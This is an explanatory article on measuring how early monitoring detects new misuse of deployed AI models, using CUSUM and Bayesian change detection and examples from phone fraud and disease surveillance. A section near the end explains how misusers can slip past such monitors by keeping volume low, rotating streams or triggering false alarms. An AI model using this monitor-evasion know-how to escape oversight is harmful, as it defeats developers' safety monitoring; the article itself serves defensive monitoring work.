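# Detection Lead Time: Measuring How Early Monitoring Finds New Misuse of Deployed AI Systems

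## What detection lead time is, and what accuracy scores leave out

Detection lead time is the interval between a monitoring system's alarm about a new pattern of harm and a reference event, such as the first public report of that harm. If the lead time is positive, the alarm came first and somebody had time to act on it. Epidemiologists and teams that look for fraud and computer intrusions time their alarms in a similar way. The measure is now also relevant to companies that run large AI models, because some people use ChatGPT or Claude to run scams or write malware, and their methods change.

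An *emerging misuse pattern* is a way of using an AI system for harm that is new, or newly growing, and does not yet have its own category or detector. Most published tests of misuse monitors measure the share of known kinds of misuse that a monitor recognises, so they have little bearing on emerging patterns. A monitor can score very well on these tests and still catch every new pattern too late.

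### How developers watch a deployed model

Monitoring starts with classifiers, which are small, fast models that sort text into categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a typical arrangement. A first classifier scans every conversation and flags those that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. Those go to a second, slower model, which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. The system covers only those two domains, so some other layer has to catch a romance scam.

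The slower layers work on stored conversations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations with heavier analysis, and periodic reviews of aggregated logs, which can reveal failures that real-time classifiers miss. OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), because a single exchange may look innocent.

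Anthropic also employs human investigators as a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection does not catch, according to its *Societal Impacts*. Their tools summarise large volumes of conversations, so an analyst can look for patterns without reading every log. Some leads come from outside the company. The investigation of a network in Cambodia in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a tip from WhatsApp. It is hard to say how much developers depend on human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, but that study looked at production incidents in general rather than misuse.

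Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out a sequence in which a lead is followed by an investigation, then bans, then improvements to the classifiers. A new pattern of misuse usually gets its own detector only after somebody has found it by other means.

### Five dates and three intervals

*Onset* is the moment the pattern first occurs on the monitored system. The *alarm* is the first signal that the monitoring system raises about it. *Confirmation* comes when an analyst decides that the signal is real, and *action* when the developer first does something protective, such as banning accounts. The *reference event* is the later event against which one judges earliness: the first serious harm, the first public report, or discovery by an older method. Three intervals follow:

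- detection delay = alarm − onset
- lead time = reference event − alarm
- usable lead time = reference event − first protective action

Suppose a group of fraudsters starts using a chatbot on day 0 to write forged court summonses that demand a fine. The developer's monitor raises an alarm on day 12. An investigator confirms it on day 16, the company bans the accounts on day 18, and a newspaper publishes the first report of the scheme on day 40. The detection delay is 12 days. The lead time is 40 − 12 = 28 days. The usable lead time is 40 − 18 = 22 days, because it took six days to confirm the alarm and decide to ban the accounts.

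If the newspaper instead publishes on day 10, the monitor's delay is still 12 days, but the lead time is now 10 − 12 = −2 days. The usable lead time is −8 days.

Delay and lead time always add up to the interval from onset to the reference event. A developer's lead time can therefore be longer because its monitor is faster or because journalists took longer to report the misuse. Delay is a cleaner measure of the monitor, but it requires the date of onset, which is usually unknown on a live system. Much of lead time's appeal is that the alarm and the newspaper article both have known dates, but this also makes it easy to misread.

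Six days from alarm to ban is an invented but plausible figure. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a GPT-5 customer whose traffic repeatedly reached high risk thresholds first got an error and a warning email. OpenAI cut off access if the requests continued past a set period, usually seven days. Other organisations may have no set period. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quote a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Even an alarm with a long lead time has no usable lead time if nobody acts on it.

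The dates also need definitions. The European Commission's reporting template for serious AI incidents asks for a start date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it formally defines neither. Disease researchers face the same choice and state which definition they use. *A case-association cluster detection and visualisation tool*, a study of Legionnaires' disease, measures the delay from the second patient's symptoms if the alarm requires a group of two, and from the fifth patient's if it requires five. The second rule excludes the days between the first patient's symptoms and the fifth's.

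### What an accuracy score measures

*Static accuracy* is how well a detector sorts a fixed, labelled set of examples from known categories. For example, a detector might flag 95 of the 100 harmful conversations in a test set and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. Its *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of harmful examples it flags, here 95%. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, here 95 out of 104, or 91%.

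Most published figures for misuse monitors are accuracy scores. On a fixed set of deliberately hard examples, OpenAI measured recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Academic tests often measure recall at a fixed level of false positives, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) does.

Precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use, because precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all traffic that is harmful. The base rate was one in ten in the test set above, but it can be thousands of times lower in real traffic. OpenAI forecast from a simulation on real conversations that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. In a million such turns, the imaginary detector would flag about 82 of the 86 violations, along with about 10,000 harmless turns, or 1% of the rest.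 Precision would fall from 91% to 0.8%, and a reviewer would have to work through more than 120 flags for each real violation. If the developer could cut false positives to one in 10,000 harmless turns, the detector would wrongly flag only about 100, and precision would rise to 45%.

When an alarm is about a pattern rather than a single message, the more natural measure is the *false alarm rate*, the number of false alarms per unit of time. Its inverse is the mean time between false alarms. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2009) compared outbreak detectors on hepatitis A data from Western Australia at two settings, one false alarm in about 20 outbreak-free days and one in about 100. At the looser setting, methods that add up small daily excesses were faster than the hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers whether an area is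 in a normal or an outbreak state, and about as sensitive. At the stricter setting, the hidden Markov model found more outbreaks and generally found the larger ones sooner.

A detection delay means little without its false alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off every day has a delay of zero. Some disease researchers plot delay against false alarm rate in what they call an AMOC curve, which appears in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*.

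### A high score and a late alarm

In the forged-summons example, the developer might have a classifier with 95% sensitivity across twenty known categories of misuse, none of which covers forged legal documents. Each request looks like ordinary legal drafting, so the classifier flags these conversations about as often as it flags harmless ones, say 1% of the time. If the fraudsters hold 50 conversations a day, the classifier flags one every two days, among thousands of false flags. A reviewer who opens it sees a summons and closes it. Four months later, a victim complains to the press. The classifier's score is still 95%, because the test set contains no forged summonses. Live traffic would not correct the score quickly either, because true labels after deployment often come late, cost a lot, or never arrive, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

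The second detector is much cruder. It sorts conversations by topic, counts them each day, and raises an alarm when a count rises more than three standard deviations above normal. Requests for official-looking payment demands normally average 100 a day. If they arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 10 and the alarm threshold is 130. The fraudsters add 5 conversations on the first day, 10 on the second, and so on. By day 7 the expected count is 135, and the alarm has most likely gone off already.

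This second detector would score badly on the standard test set because it cannot distinguish a harmful summons from a real one and misses any misuse that continues at a steady level. With a thousand topics to watch, it would also raise one or two false alarms a day. It is fast only when the pattern is large relative to the topic's normal traffic. If the same fraud occurred in a topic with 10,000 conversations a day, the standard deviation would be 100, and the excess would not reach the required 300 until about day 60. Real traffic is also more erratic than this arithmetic assumes. The example does not justify discarding classifiers, but it does show that a 95% score on twenty categories puts no limit on the delay in detecting a twenty-first.

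Something similar happens with real algorithms. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, tested three methods on simulated outbreaks modelled on English health data. Among the versions with specificity above 90% (no alarm on more than nine in ten outbreak-free days), Farrington Flexible had the best sensitivity and specificity, but RAMMIE typically found outbreaks two to three days earlier and was the most likely to find them at all. This is possible because the study defines sensitivity as the share of outbreak days with an alarm. A method that starts late can still raise alarms on most days of an outbreak, and a method that raises its only alarm on the second day finds the outbreak early but has low sensitivity.

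AI researchers have begun to score timing as well. *StepShield* (2026) argues that tests of monitors for AI agents should measure when a monitor detects a problem, not only whether it does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) credits a monitor only if its first flag falls between the first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Both measure timing in steps within a single session, which is different from measuring detection over the weeks in which a new pattern spreads from account to account.

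### Early compared with what, and for which cases

The newspaper report on day 40 was one choice of reference event. Two others, with the alarm still on day 12 and the bans on day 18, give quite different results:

| Reference event | Day | Lead time (days) | Usable lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First victim pays a false fine | 15 | 3 | −3 |
| An older filter finds the same accounts | 25 | 13 | 7 |
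| First newspaper report | 40 | 28 | 22 |

A company could truthfully announce that it was "28 days ahead of the press" in a case where it acted three days after the first victim had paid. First serious harm is the reference event that matters most for protection, but it is also the hardest to date because victims may not notice for weeks.

A public report is easier to date, but its timing depends on other people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which proposes searching social media for accounts of AI harms, acknowledges that this method cannot detect a harm before affected people choose to speak. Discovery by an older method has a different drawback, because it measures one detector against another. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks*, a French influenza study, dated each epidemic from the week in which regional data crossed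 an official threshold. A hospital alarm that began earlier and was still running that week counted as correct. Such an alarm is early relative to the official system, but patients had been falling ill before either signal.

Successful monitoring can also make lead time impossible to measure. If the bans on day 18 end the scheme, the newspaper may never write about it. There would then be no reference event to measure against, even though this is the best outcome for the developer.

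Cases that a monitor never detects cause the opposite problem, since they have no alarm and so no delay to average. Suppose monitor A finds 4 of 10 new patterns after an average of 4 days, and monitor B finds 9 of 10 after an average of 10 days. On average delay alone, A looks more than twice as fast, though it missed six of the ten patterns. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* also leaves missed outbreaks out of its average delay, though it separately reports the share of outbreaks detected. Watkins and colleagues instead assigned every undetected outbreak a delay of 28 days. By that rule, A averages 18.4 days and B averages 11.8, so B ranks as faster. The 28-day figure is a convention, and a different one would change both averages. The Legionnaires' study avoids choosing a figure by counting a missed outbreak as an infinite delay and taking the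 median, which for A would be infinite.

Whichever rule one uses, an average delay should be reported with the share of misuse never detected. In their proposed principles for AI monitoring, Sidhu and colleagues ask developers to minimise both the mean time to detection and the likelihood that an incident goes undetected. That likelihood is much harder to measure on a live system, because records leave out misuse that nobody has found yet. This omission also makes delays calculated from past cases look too short.

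## The mathematics of detecting a change quickly

*Quickest change detection* is a branch of statistics that grew out of factory quality control. It assumes that observations, such as daily counts of flagged conversations, follow one probability distribution before onset and a different one afterwards. Each day a rule either raises an alarm or waits for another count. The aim is the shortest average detection delay for a given mean time between false alarms.

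The simplest results assume that counts on different days are independent, that the change is sudden and permanent, and that the statistician knows in advance how the counts are distributed before and after it. Real misuse of an AI system is likely to violate all three assumptions. The simple case is still useful because it shows what the detection delay depends on, and because much of the later theory adapts it to weaker assumptions.

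### Page's running sum

The oldest method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, compares each new measurement with a fixed limit, as the topic counter in the forged-summons example did. *Quickest Change Detection*, a review of the field by Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), explains that such a chart can be unacceptably slow to find a small change because it ignores all earlier measurements.

E. S. Page's remedy, in "Continuous inspection schemes" (1954), was to add up the evidence from day to day. His method is the *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. Take a stream of flagged conversations that normally averages 10 a day, and suppose a new pattern would raise the average to 15. If the conversations arrive independently, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. Each day's score is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that day's count at 15 a day divided by its probability at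 10 a day. For Poisson counts this comes to

- score = 0.405 × count − 5

A count of 13 or more fits the new rate better and scores above zero, while 12 or fewer scores below. The CUSUM keeps a single number, W, and updates it once a day:

- W today = max(0, W yesterday + today's score)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. Without the reset to zero, a quiet month would push the sum far below zero, and a new pattern would have to make up that deficit before it could trigger the alarm. If the operator wants a mean time of G between false alarms, a threshold of ln(G) guarantees at least that, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). For one false alarm a year, G is 365 days and the threshold is ln(365), or about 5.9.

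Here are ten days of invented counts, with the new pattern starting on day 6:

| Day | Count | Score | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 8 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.27 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 18 | 2.30 | 4.06 |
| 9 | 15 | 1.08 | 5.14 |
| 10 | 17 | 1.89 | 7.03 |

The 14 on day 3 raises W a little, and the 8 on day 4 returns it to zero. From day 6 the scores are all positive, though day 7 adds almost nothing. W passes 5.9 on day 10, so the detection delay is four days. A three-standard-deviation limit for this stream would be 19.5, and no single day reaches it. The CUSUM also estimates the onset as the day after W was last zero, which here is day 6.

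### A probability instead of a sum

Page's rule requires no assumption about when a new pattern is likely to appear, whereas the Bayesian version, which Albert Shiryaev published in 1963, starts from a probability distribution over when it will appear. As Karunamuni and Zhang summarise his result in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, if the change has the same small chance ρ of arriving on each day, the best rule is to stop as soon as the probability that it has already arrived exceeds a fixed level.

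The daily update has two steps. If yesterday's probability was p, the first step raises it to q = p + (1 − p)ρ to account for the chance that the pattern started overnight. The second step uses Bayes' rule to update q with today's count, giving qL / (qL + 1 − q), where L is the probability ratio whose logarithm is the CUSUM score.

With ρ at 1%, the counts in the table give a probability of 1% after day 5, which then rises to 9%, 12%, 60%, 82% and 97% over days 6 to 10. An alarm level of 95% would keep the chance of an alarm before the pattern starts to at most 5%. On these counts, the alarm comes on day 10, the same day as the CUSUM alarm.

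A probability of 97% is more useful to an investigator than "W = 7.03". But that probability depends on ρ, and nobody knows how often new misuse patterns appear in a given stream. If ρ is set to 0.1%, the same ten counts give a probability of 74%, which is too low to raise an alarm.

Shiryaev's probability can also be used to reduce the number of observations, which helps when each one needs a slow model or a human reader. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a variant with a second, lower threshold. While the probability is below this threshold, the rule skips observations and the probability rises only through ρ. On normally distributed data with moderate false alarm probabilities, the variant cut the number of observations before the change by more than half and kept the delay within 10% of Shiryaev's.

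### The worst case and the limit on speed

Gary Lorden removed the need for ρ by using the worst case. His criterion considers every possible onset date and every possible history of counts before it, and judges a rule by the largest average delay among them. For the CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero when the pattern starts, as in the table. If the pattern had started on day 4, W would have had a head start of 0.68. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of Lorden's early work on the problem to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

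*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that simple rules, including the CUSUM, are asymptotically optimal by this criterion. As G grows, the ratio between the CUSUM's worst-case delay and the best possible one approaches 1. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal under the assumptions above, meaning that no rule with the same mean time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. Some statisticians find Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging the delay over the histories and taking the worst case only over onset dates, and the CUSUM is still asymptotically optimal by that measure.

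The size of the best possible delay is approximately

- delay ≈ ln(G) / I

where I is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old one. In words, I is the average daily score while the pattern is present, or how much evidence a typical day supplies. In the stream above it is 1.08. Since scores are logarithms, a typical day there multiplies the odds in favour of the pattern by e^1.08, or about 3. The formula is easy to see from the CUSUM: W climbs by I a day on average and has to reach ln(G). It is harder to prove that no other rule can do better as G grows. The limit remains a starting point for new work such as *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026).

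Detection delay grows with the logarithm of G, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. In the 10-a-day stream, going from one false alarm a year to one in ten years adds ln(10)/1.08, or about two days. An AMOC curve with a logarithmic scale for false alarms should therefore be close to a straight line, and a simulation in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) produces one with a slope of about 1/I. Delay is inversely proportional to I, so a pattern that supplies a tenth of the evidence each day takes about ten times as long to find.

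### A thousand flags a day

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 conversations a day, again with Poisson variation, and the developer will accept one false alarm a year. The formula gives very different delays for large and small patterns, and for the same small pattern in different streams:

| What the CUSUM watches | Extra flags a day | G (days) | I per day | ln(G)/I (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 flags | 50 | 365 | 1.23 | 4.8 |
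| All 1,000 flags | 5 | 365 | 0.0125 | 473 |
| One stream of 10 | 5 | 365 | 1.08 | 5.5 |
| One stream of 10 | 5 | 36,500 | 1.08 | 9.7 |

For small changes, I is roughly the extra volume squared, divided by twice the normal volume. A pattern one tenth the size therefore provides about a hundredth of the evidence, which is why the delay rises from 5 days to 473.

The best achievable delay must be shorter than 473 days, because a rule that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random about once a year would have an average delay of only 365 days. The formula holds when G is long compared with 1/I, which here is 80 days. Exact formulas exist for a CUSUM that runs in continuous time. The threshold b solves e^b − b − 1 = G × I, and the delay is (b − 1 + e^−b) / I, which is about 93 days here.

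Splitting the flags into 100 streams of 10 makes the five extra conversations easier to detect, because they are compared with 10 flags instead of 1,000. The third row understates the delay, however, because it allows each stream one false alarm a year, or a hundred a year in total. Keeping the total at one a year requires raising each stream's G a hundredfold, to 36,500 days, which adds about four days to the delay. The developer then finds the pattern in about 10 days instead of about 93, with the same overall false alarm rate.

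This is a strong argument for splitting the data finely, since the benefit comes from I and the added delay only from a logarithm. But splitting works only if the new pattern falls mostly within one stream, and the developer has to draw the boundaries, for example by clustering conversations by topic, before knowing what the pattern is. If 50 extra flags a day are spread evenly over all 100 streams, each stream gets half an extra flag a day and supplies 0.012 of evidence. Separate alarms would then need months to find a pattern that a CUSUM on the total would find in five days.

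Some patterns are too faint for either to detect. The forged summonses added only one flag every two days to thousands of false ones, and a CUSUM on the total would do no better than an alarm raised at random.

The formula is also rough for short delays, because the counts arrive once a day and a single day can move W by a fifth or more of the threshold. Delays of 4.8 and 5.5 days therefore both mean "about five". Even the refined approximations can be quite inaccurate when false alarms are common. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared one for Shiryaev's rule with simulations. When the chance of a false alarm was 12%, the approximation predicted a delay of 10.3 observations, but the simulated delay was 6.9. When the chance was about 6 in a million, the prediction was closer, at 30.2 observations compared with 27.6 in the simulation.

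These figures are averages, and individual delays vary widely, so a single impressive lead time is weak evidence that a detector is fast. Xie and colleagues show one simulated series in which the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations later, though the continuous-time formula puts that rule's average delay above 200. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's illustration, Shiryaev's rule takes about 500 observations to detect the same change. The rules and thresholds differ, but luck probably explains a good part of the gap.

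### When nobody knows how large the change will be

The CUSUM in the table was designed for the correct new average, 15. If the pattern adds only 2 a day instead of 5, the average score is 12 × 0.405 − 5, which is slightly below zero. W then keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm is raised only after a chance run of high counts. Underestimating the increase adds much less delay. If the pattern adds 10 a day, W climbs by 3.1 a day, against 3.9 for a CUSUM designed for that size, and the delay is 1.9 days instead of 1.5. It is therefore safer to design for the smallest increase worth catching. The "robust" tests that Veeravalli and Banerjee review formalise this idea, as they are designed for the hardest case in a stated range.

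The *generalised likelihood ratio* test does not require choosing a size in advance. Each day it computes the score for every combination of onset date and size of change, and it raises an alarm if the highest score passes the threshold. Lorden proposed a version in his 1971 paper for a broad family of distributions that includes the Poisson. He showed that as false alarms become rare, its delay approaches ln(G)/I whatever the size of the change, which is, to a first approximation, the same delay as if the size had been known in advance.

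The generalised test takes more computation than the CUSUM because it generally needs the whole history, or at least a long window of it, while the CUSUM needs only yesterday's W. Moustakides's exact optimality result also does not carry over to the generalised test. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that a robust test can detect some sizes of change significantly faster than Lorden's when the false alarm rate is moderate.

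Neither kind of test helps if the count stays the same. If fraudsters drop one scam and start another at the same volume in the same stream, I is zero, so no rule that uses only that count can detect the switch.

### Gradual growth

New misuse usually starts small, as one person's experiment that others may copy, so evidence builds up slowly at first. The simplest way to adapt the formula is to find when the accumulated evidence reaches ln(G).

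Suppose the pattern adds one conversation to the 10-a-day stream on its first day, two on its second, and so on. The first four days provide only 1.4 of the 5.9 units of evidence needed. The total passes 5.9 on day 7, compared with 5.5 days for a pattern that adds a constant 5 a day from the start. In both cases, just under 30 harmful conversations have occurred by then. An ordinary CUSUM designed for a constant 15 a day would reach 5.9 at about day 8, only about a day later, despite assuming the wrong shape. If the pattern grows ten times more slowly, the evidence takes about 34 days to accumulate, during which about 60 harmful conversations occur.

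Xie and colleagues survey rules for detecting changes that pass through several temporary phases before settling. Because the start and length of each phase are unknown, the rules use the values that best fit the data. Their detection delays are asymptotically the shortest possible, though in some cases this requires further conditions. The guarantee on false alarms still holds because it concerns only the days before onset.

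### Drift in normal use

A moving baseline is a more serious problem because it invalidates the false alarm guarantee. Suppose a CUSUM is designed to detect 50 extra flags a day above a baseline of 1,000. Its score rises on days with more than 1,025 flags. If the company gains customers and the normal average grows by 3% to 1,030, an ordinary day raises the score, and false alarms come roughly every two weeks instead of once a year. Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows also make false alarms more frequent.

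Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to data in which each day depends on earlier ones, so a developer can account for regular patterns by scoring each count against the count expected from the previous days and the day of the week. If the model of normal use is right, the delay is still about ln(G)/I, where I is now the long-run average score. Veeravalli and Banerjee think it reasonable to assume the baseline is known when changes are rare or there is time to estimate it beforehand.

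Neither condition is safe to assume for a product whose use keeps changing. If a developer continually re-estimates the baseline from recent weeks, a pattern that grows slowly enough becomes part of the baseline and never sets off an alarm. The developer can't use the counts alone to tell a slow rise in misuse from a slow rise in customers. That requires another measurement, such as the total number of conversations, which helps only if harmless flags grow in step with it. Whether a method copes with realistic drift is mostly an empirical question, which researchers usually try to answer by adding simulated outbreaks to real data.

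### Many streams with an unknown spread

A developer who watches 100 streams does not know whether a new pattern will appear in one of them or in thirty. Xie and colleagues describe a different rule for each situation. For a pattern confined to one stream, a suitable rule is to raise an alarm when any stream's CUSUM crosses its threshold. Adding the CUSUMs together suits a change that affects most streams, but if only one stream is affected, random fluctuations in the other 99 would hide the change. A compromise is to assume that each stream has some small probability of being affected and combine the scores accordingly. This gives weight to a few high-scoring streams and discounts small fluctuations in the rest.

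With thousands of streams, a false alarm rate is hard to interpret because some stream will nearly always be in alarm. Xie and colleagues mention an alternative, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of streams flagged as changed in which nothing has changed. This is closer to what matters to investigators, who can tolerate two wasted cases in ten. But limiting that share does not determine the number of false alarms per year, so delays measured under such a limit are not directly comparable with ln(G)/I.

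### An adversary who keeps volume low

People who misuse a model can adapt their behaviour to the monitor, and the theory handles one of their choices well, namely when to start. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe later work by Moustakides, who considered an adversary who sees all the data and picks the onset date that makes the delay longest. The resulting delay is exactly Lorden's worst case, so the CUSUM's optimality also holds against this adversary.

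Moustakides's theorem holds for whatever change occurs, but it does not cover the attacker's choice of volume, which determines I, the evidence per day. Halving the daily volume of harmful conversations cuts I to about a quarter and makes the delay about four times as long, so about twice as many harmful conversations get through before the alarm. In a stream of 10 a day with G at 36,500 days, an attacker who adds 5 conversations a day gets about 50 through before the alarm, and one who adds 1 a day gets about 130 through.

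Slower misuse produces more harmful conversations before an alarm, but only up to a point. When the CUSUM is applied to all 1,000 flags and G is a year, misuse at 50 conversations a day produces roughly 240 harmful conversations before the alarm, and misuse at 5 a day produces about 460. At 1 a day the total falls to about 250, because a chance alarm will probably come first. The true total may be higher, since investigators who respond to a chance alarm would have to find the one new flag among a thousand.

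An attacker can also move between topics or accounts, so that no stream accumulates much evidence. Xie and colleagues cite work on this problem, which is called a moving anomaly. Separate CUSUMs do not suit it, but if the streams are alike, a CUSUM on the average of their likelihood ratios is exactly optimal by a worst-case criterion. Even this optimal method is weak, because the streams the attacker is not using dilute each day's evidence.

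Finally, an attacker may create false alarms on purpose, for example by flooding a harmless topic with suspicious requests. The survey describes a defence from research on sensor networks, where an intruder may control some of the sensors. This defence raises an alarm only after several CUSUMs have crossed their thresholds, and it works when a real change affects most of the sensors. It would miss a misuse pattern confined to one stream, because that pattern would set off only one CUSUM.

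## Experiments in which the start of the harm is known

The formulas for detection delay depend on assumptions about the data, so researchers also test detectors on real records. These tests need harmful events whose start is known. Researchers can replay old records in which investigators have already marked the harm, or take records of ordinary activity and add a simulated event on a chosen date. *Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (2026), a working document for network engineers, proposes a benchmark that uses both replay and injected faults.

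### Cloned mobile phones

In the 1990s, American mobile phones broadcast two identifying numbers without encryption. A thief with cheap equipment could pick up the numbers and program them into another phone, and the network then billed the thief's calls to the victim. When the victim complained, the phone company credited the calls. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, used these credits to label fraudulent calls in four months of call records from the New York area.

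The DC-1 system built a fraud detector in three stages. First, a rule-learning program compared the fraudulent calls on each account with the same customer's legitimate calls. On one account it might learn that a night-time call from the Bronx had an 89% chance of being fraudulent. Working account by account preserves context that is lost when calls are pooled. If thieves use New York numbers in Los Angeles and Los Angeles numbers in New York, neither city looks suspicious in the pooled calls. The program found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, and a selection step kept 99 of them.

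Second, DC-1 turned each rule into two monitors, which learned what was normal for each customer from 30 days without fraud. If a customer averages five minutes of night-time calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 = 5. Third, the system picked the eleven most useful monitors, learned a weight for each, and raised an alarm when the weighted sum passed a threshold.

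Fawcett and Provost tested detectors on 5,000 *account-days*, each covering one customer's calls on one day. A fifth of these contained fraud. The researchers assigned a cost of $5 to each false alarm, for an analyst's time, and 40 cents to each minute of missed fraud.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping or impossibly distant calls | 82% | $17,578 |
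| Unusually high usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Best single DC-1 monitor | 89% | $7,940 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |

The researchers tuned the threshold once for accuracy and once for cost. DC-1 came first on both measures, but the best single monitor beat the high-usage detector on accuracy and lost to it on cost. At their lowest-cost settings both were 85% accurate, yet the single monitor cost $1,000 more. The rankings differ because accuracy counts every missed day equally. A day with an hour of undetected fraud costs $24, and a day with five minutes costs $2, which is less than a false alarm. The high-usage detector will tend to miss the days when missed fraud costs little. Its cost may be understated, though, because its false alarms fall on the company's best customers.

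The researchers also tried to classify single calls, without much success, because legitimate customers sometimes make unusual calls. Their two call classifiers cost about $8,600 each, even with customer profiles added. A reviewer who reads only a single forged summons has the same difficulty.

Old records can also make a test misleading. In Fawcett and Provost (1996), *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling*, a hand-built detector had beaten DC-1 by 94% to 91%. Fawcett and Provost later found that some of the hand-built methods came from an earlier study whose data overlapped with the test data. Once they strictly separated the data, the hand-built detector fell behind DC-1. Rule learning also showed that a few strange values, such as a cell site numbered 0, predicted fraud very well, but the crediting process had written those values into the records.

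Even the start of the fraud is only roughly known. The customer and a company representative together set a range of dates for the fraud, and if they disagreed, the representative usually accepted the wider range. The recorded start may therefore be too early, which would make a detector look slower than it was.

### What an early alarm is worth

Neither column in the table measures delay, because both treat each account-day separately. In practice the company stops the fraud after the first correct alarm, so it loses money only on the days before that alarm. Suppose a thief makes an hour of calls a day for ten days. Detector A raises an alarm only on the first day, and detector B raises one on each of the last five. A misses $216 of fraud and B misses $120 if each day is counted separately. But if the company acts on the first alarm, it loses nothing with A and $120 with B. Fawcett and Provost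 acknowledged that their 1997 figures overstated costs for this reason.

Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, proposed a framework in which the value of an alarm depends on its timing. In slides for a talk of the same name, Provost (2001) writes the benefit of a correct alarm as s(τ, α, H, D), where τ is the onset, α the time of the alarm, H the history of earlier alarms and D the data. A false alarm costs f(α, H, D). For phone fraud, s could be the money saved by stopping the calls at α. The history matters because a second alarm about an account the company has already closed is worth nothing.

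The slides also recommend counting false alarms per unit of time. A detector that checks accounts every hour makes 24 times as many decisions as one that checks daily. If both are wrong in 1% of their decisions, the hourly one makes 24 times as much work for analysts.

The AMOC curve takes its name from this framework: the letters stand for activity monitoring operating characteristic. To draw one, a researcher picks a threshold, counts the false alarms on data without harmful events, and then adds simulated events and averages the delays. Each threshold gives one point. Here is an invented example with three simulated misuse patterns, each lasting ten days:

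| Threshold | False alarms a year | Delay, pattern A | Delay, pattern B | Delay, pattern C | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 | missed (10) | 6.3 |

The curve runs through the points (30, 2.3), (6, 4.7) and (1, 6.3). A better detector has a lower curve. If two curves cross, the choice of detector depends on how many false alarms the team can handle.

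At the strictest threshold the detector misses pattern C, so the table lists the delay as ten days, the pattern's whole duration. Without that entry the mean delay would be 4.5 days, and raising the threshold from 5 to 7 would appear to make detection faster. Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009), in *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*, use the same rule and allow an extra penalty.

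The curve can also show lead time. *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve* (Shen, Wong and Cooper, 2006) uses a version that plots T minus the detection time, where T is the latest time at which detection would still be useful. If T is the day on which doctors would have noticed the outbreak anyway, the vertical axis shows the lead time over the doctors.

### A simulated anthrax attack

Epidemiologists took up these methods partly because they had no data from large bioterrorist attacks to replay when testing *syndromic surveillance*. This kind of monitoring looks for unusual numbers of people with general symptoms such as a cough. Governments had spent heavily on it, and one of its purposes was to detect bioterrorism.

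Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, simulated an anthrax attack on the area around Norfolk, Virginia. Their model simulated how the spores spread through the air, who would inhale enough to fall ill, and when those people would see a doctor and have blood tests. They ran it 1,000 times for each of three release sizes and added the resulting visits to real records of respiratory complaints, starting on a random date in 2003. The detector forecast each day's visits and applied a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to the forecast errors.

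The reference event was the first positive blood culture, which came on average 3.7 days after the largest release and 4.1 days after the smallest. The researchers defined the *detection benefit* as the time surveillance saved compared with this clinical diagnosis.

| False alarms | Outbreaks found before diagnosis | Mean detection benefit |
|---|---|---|
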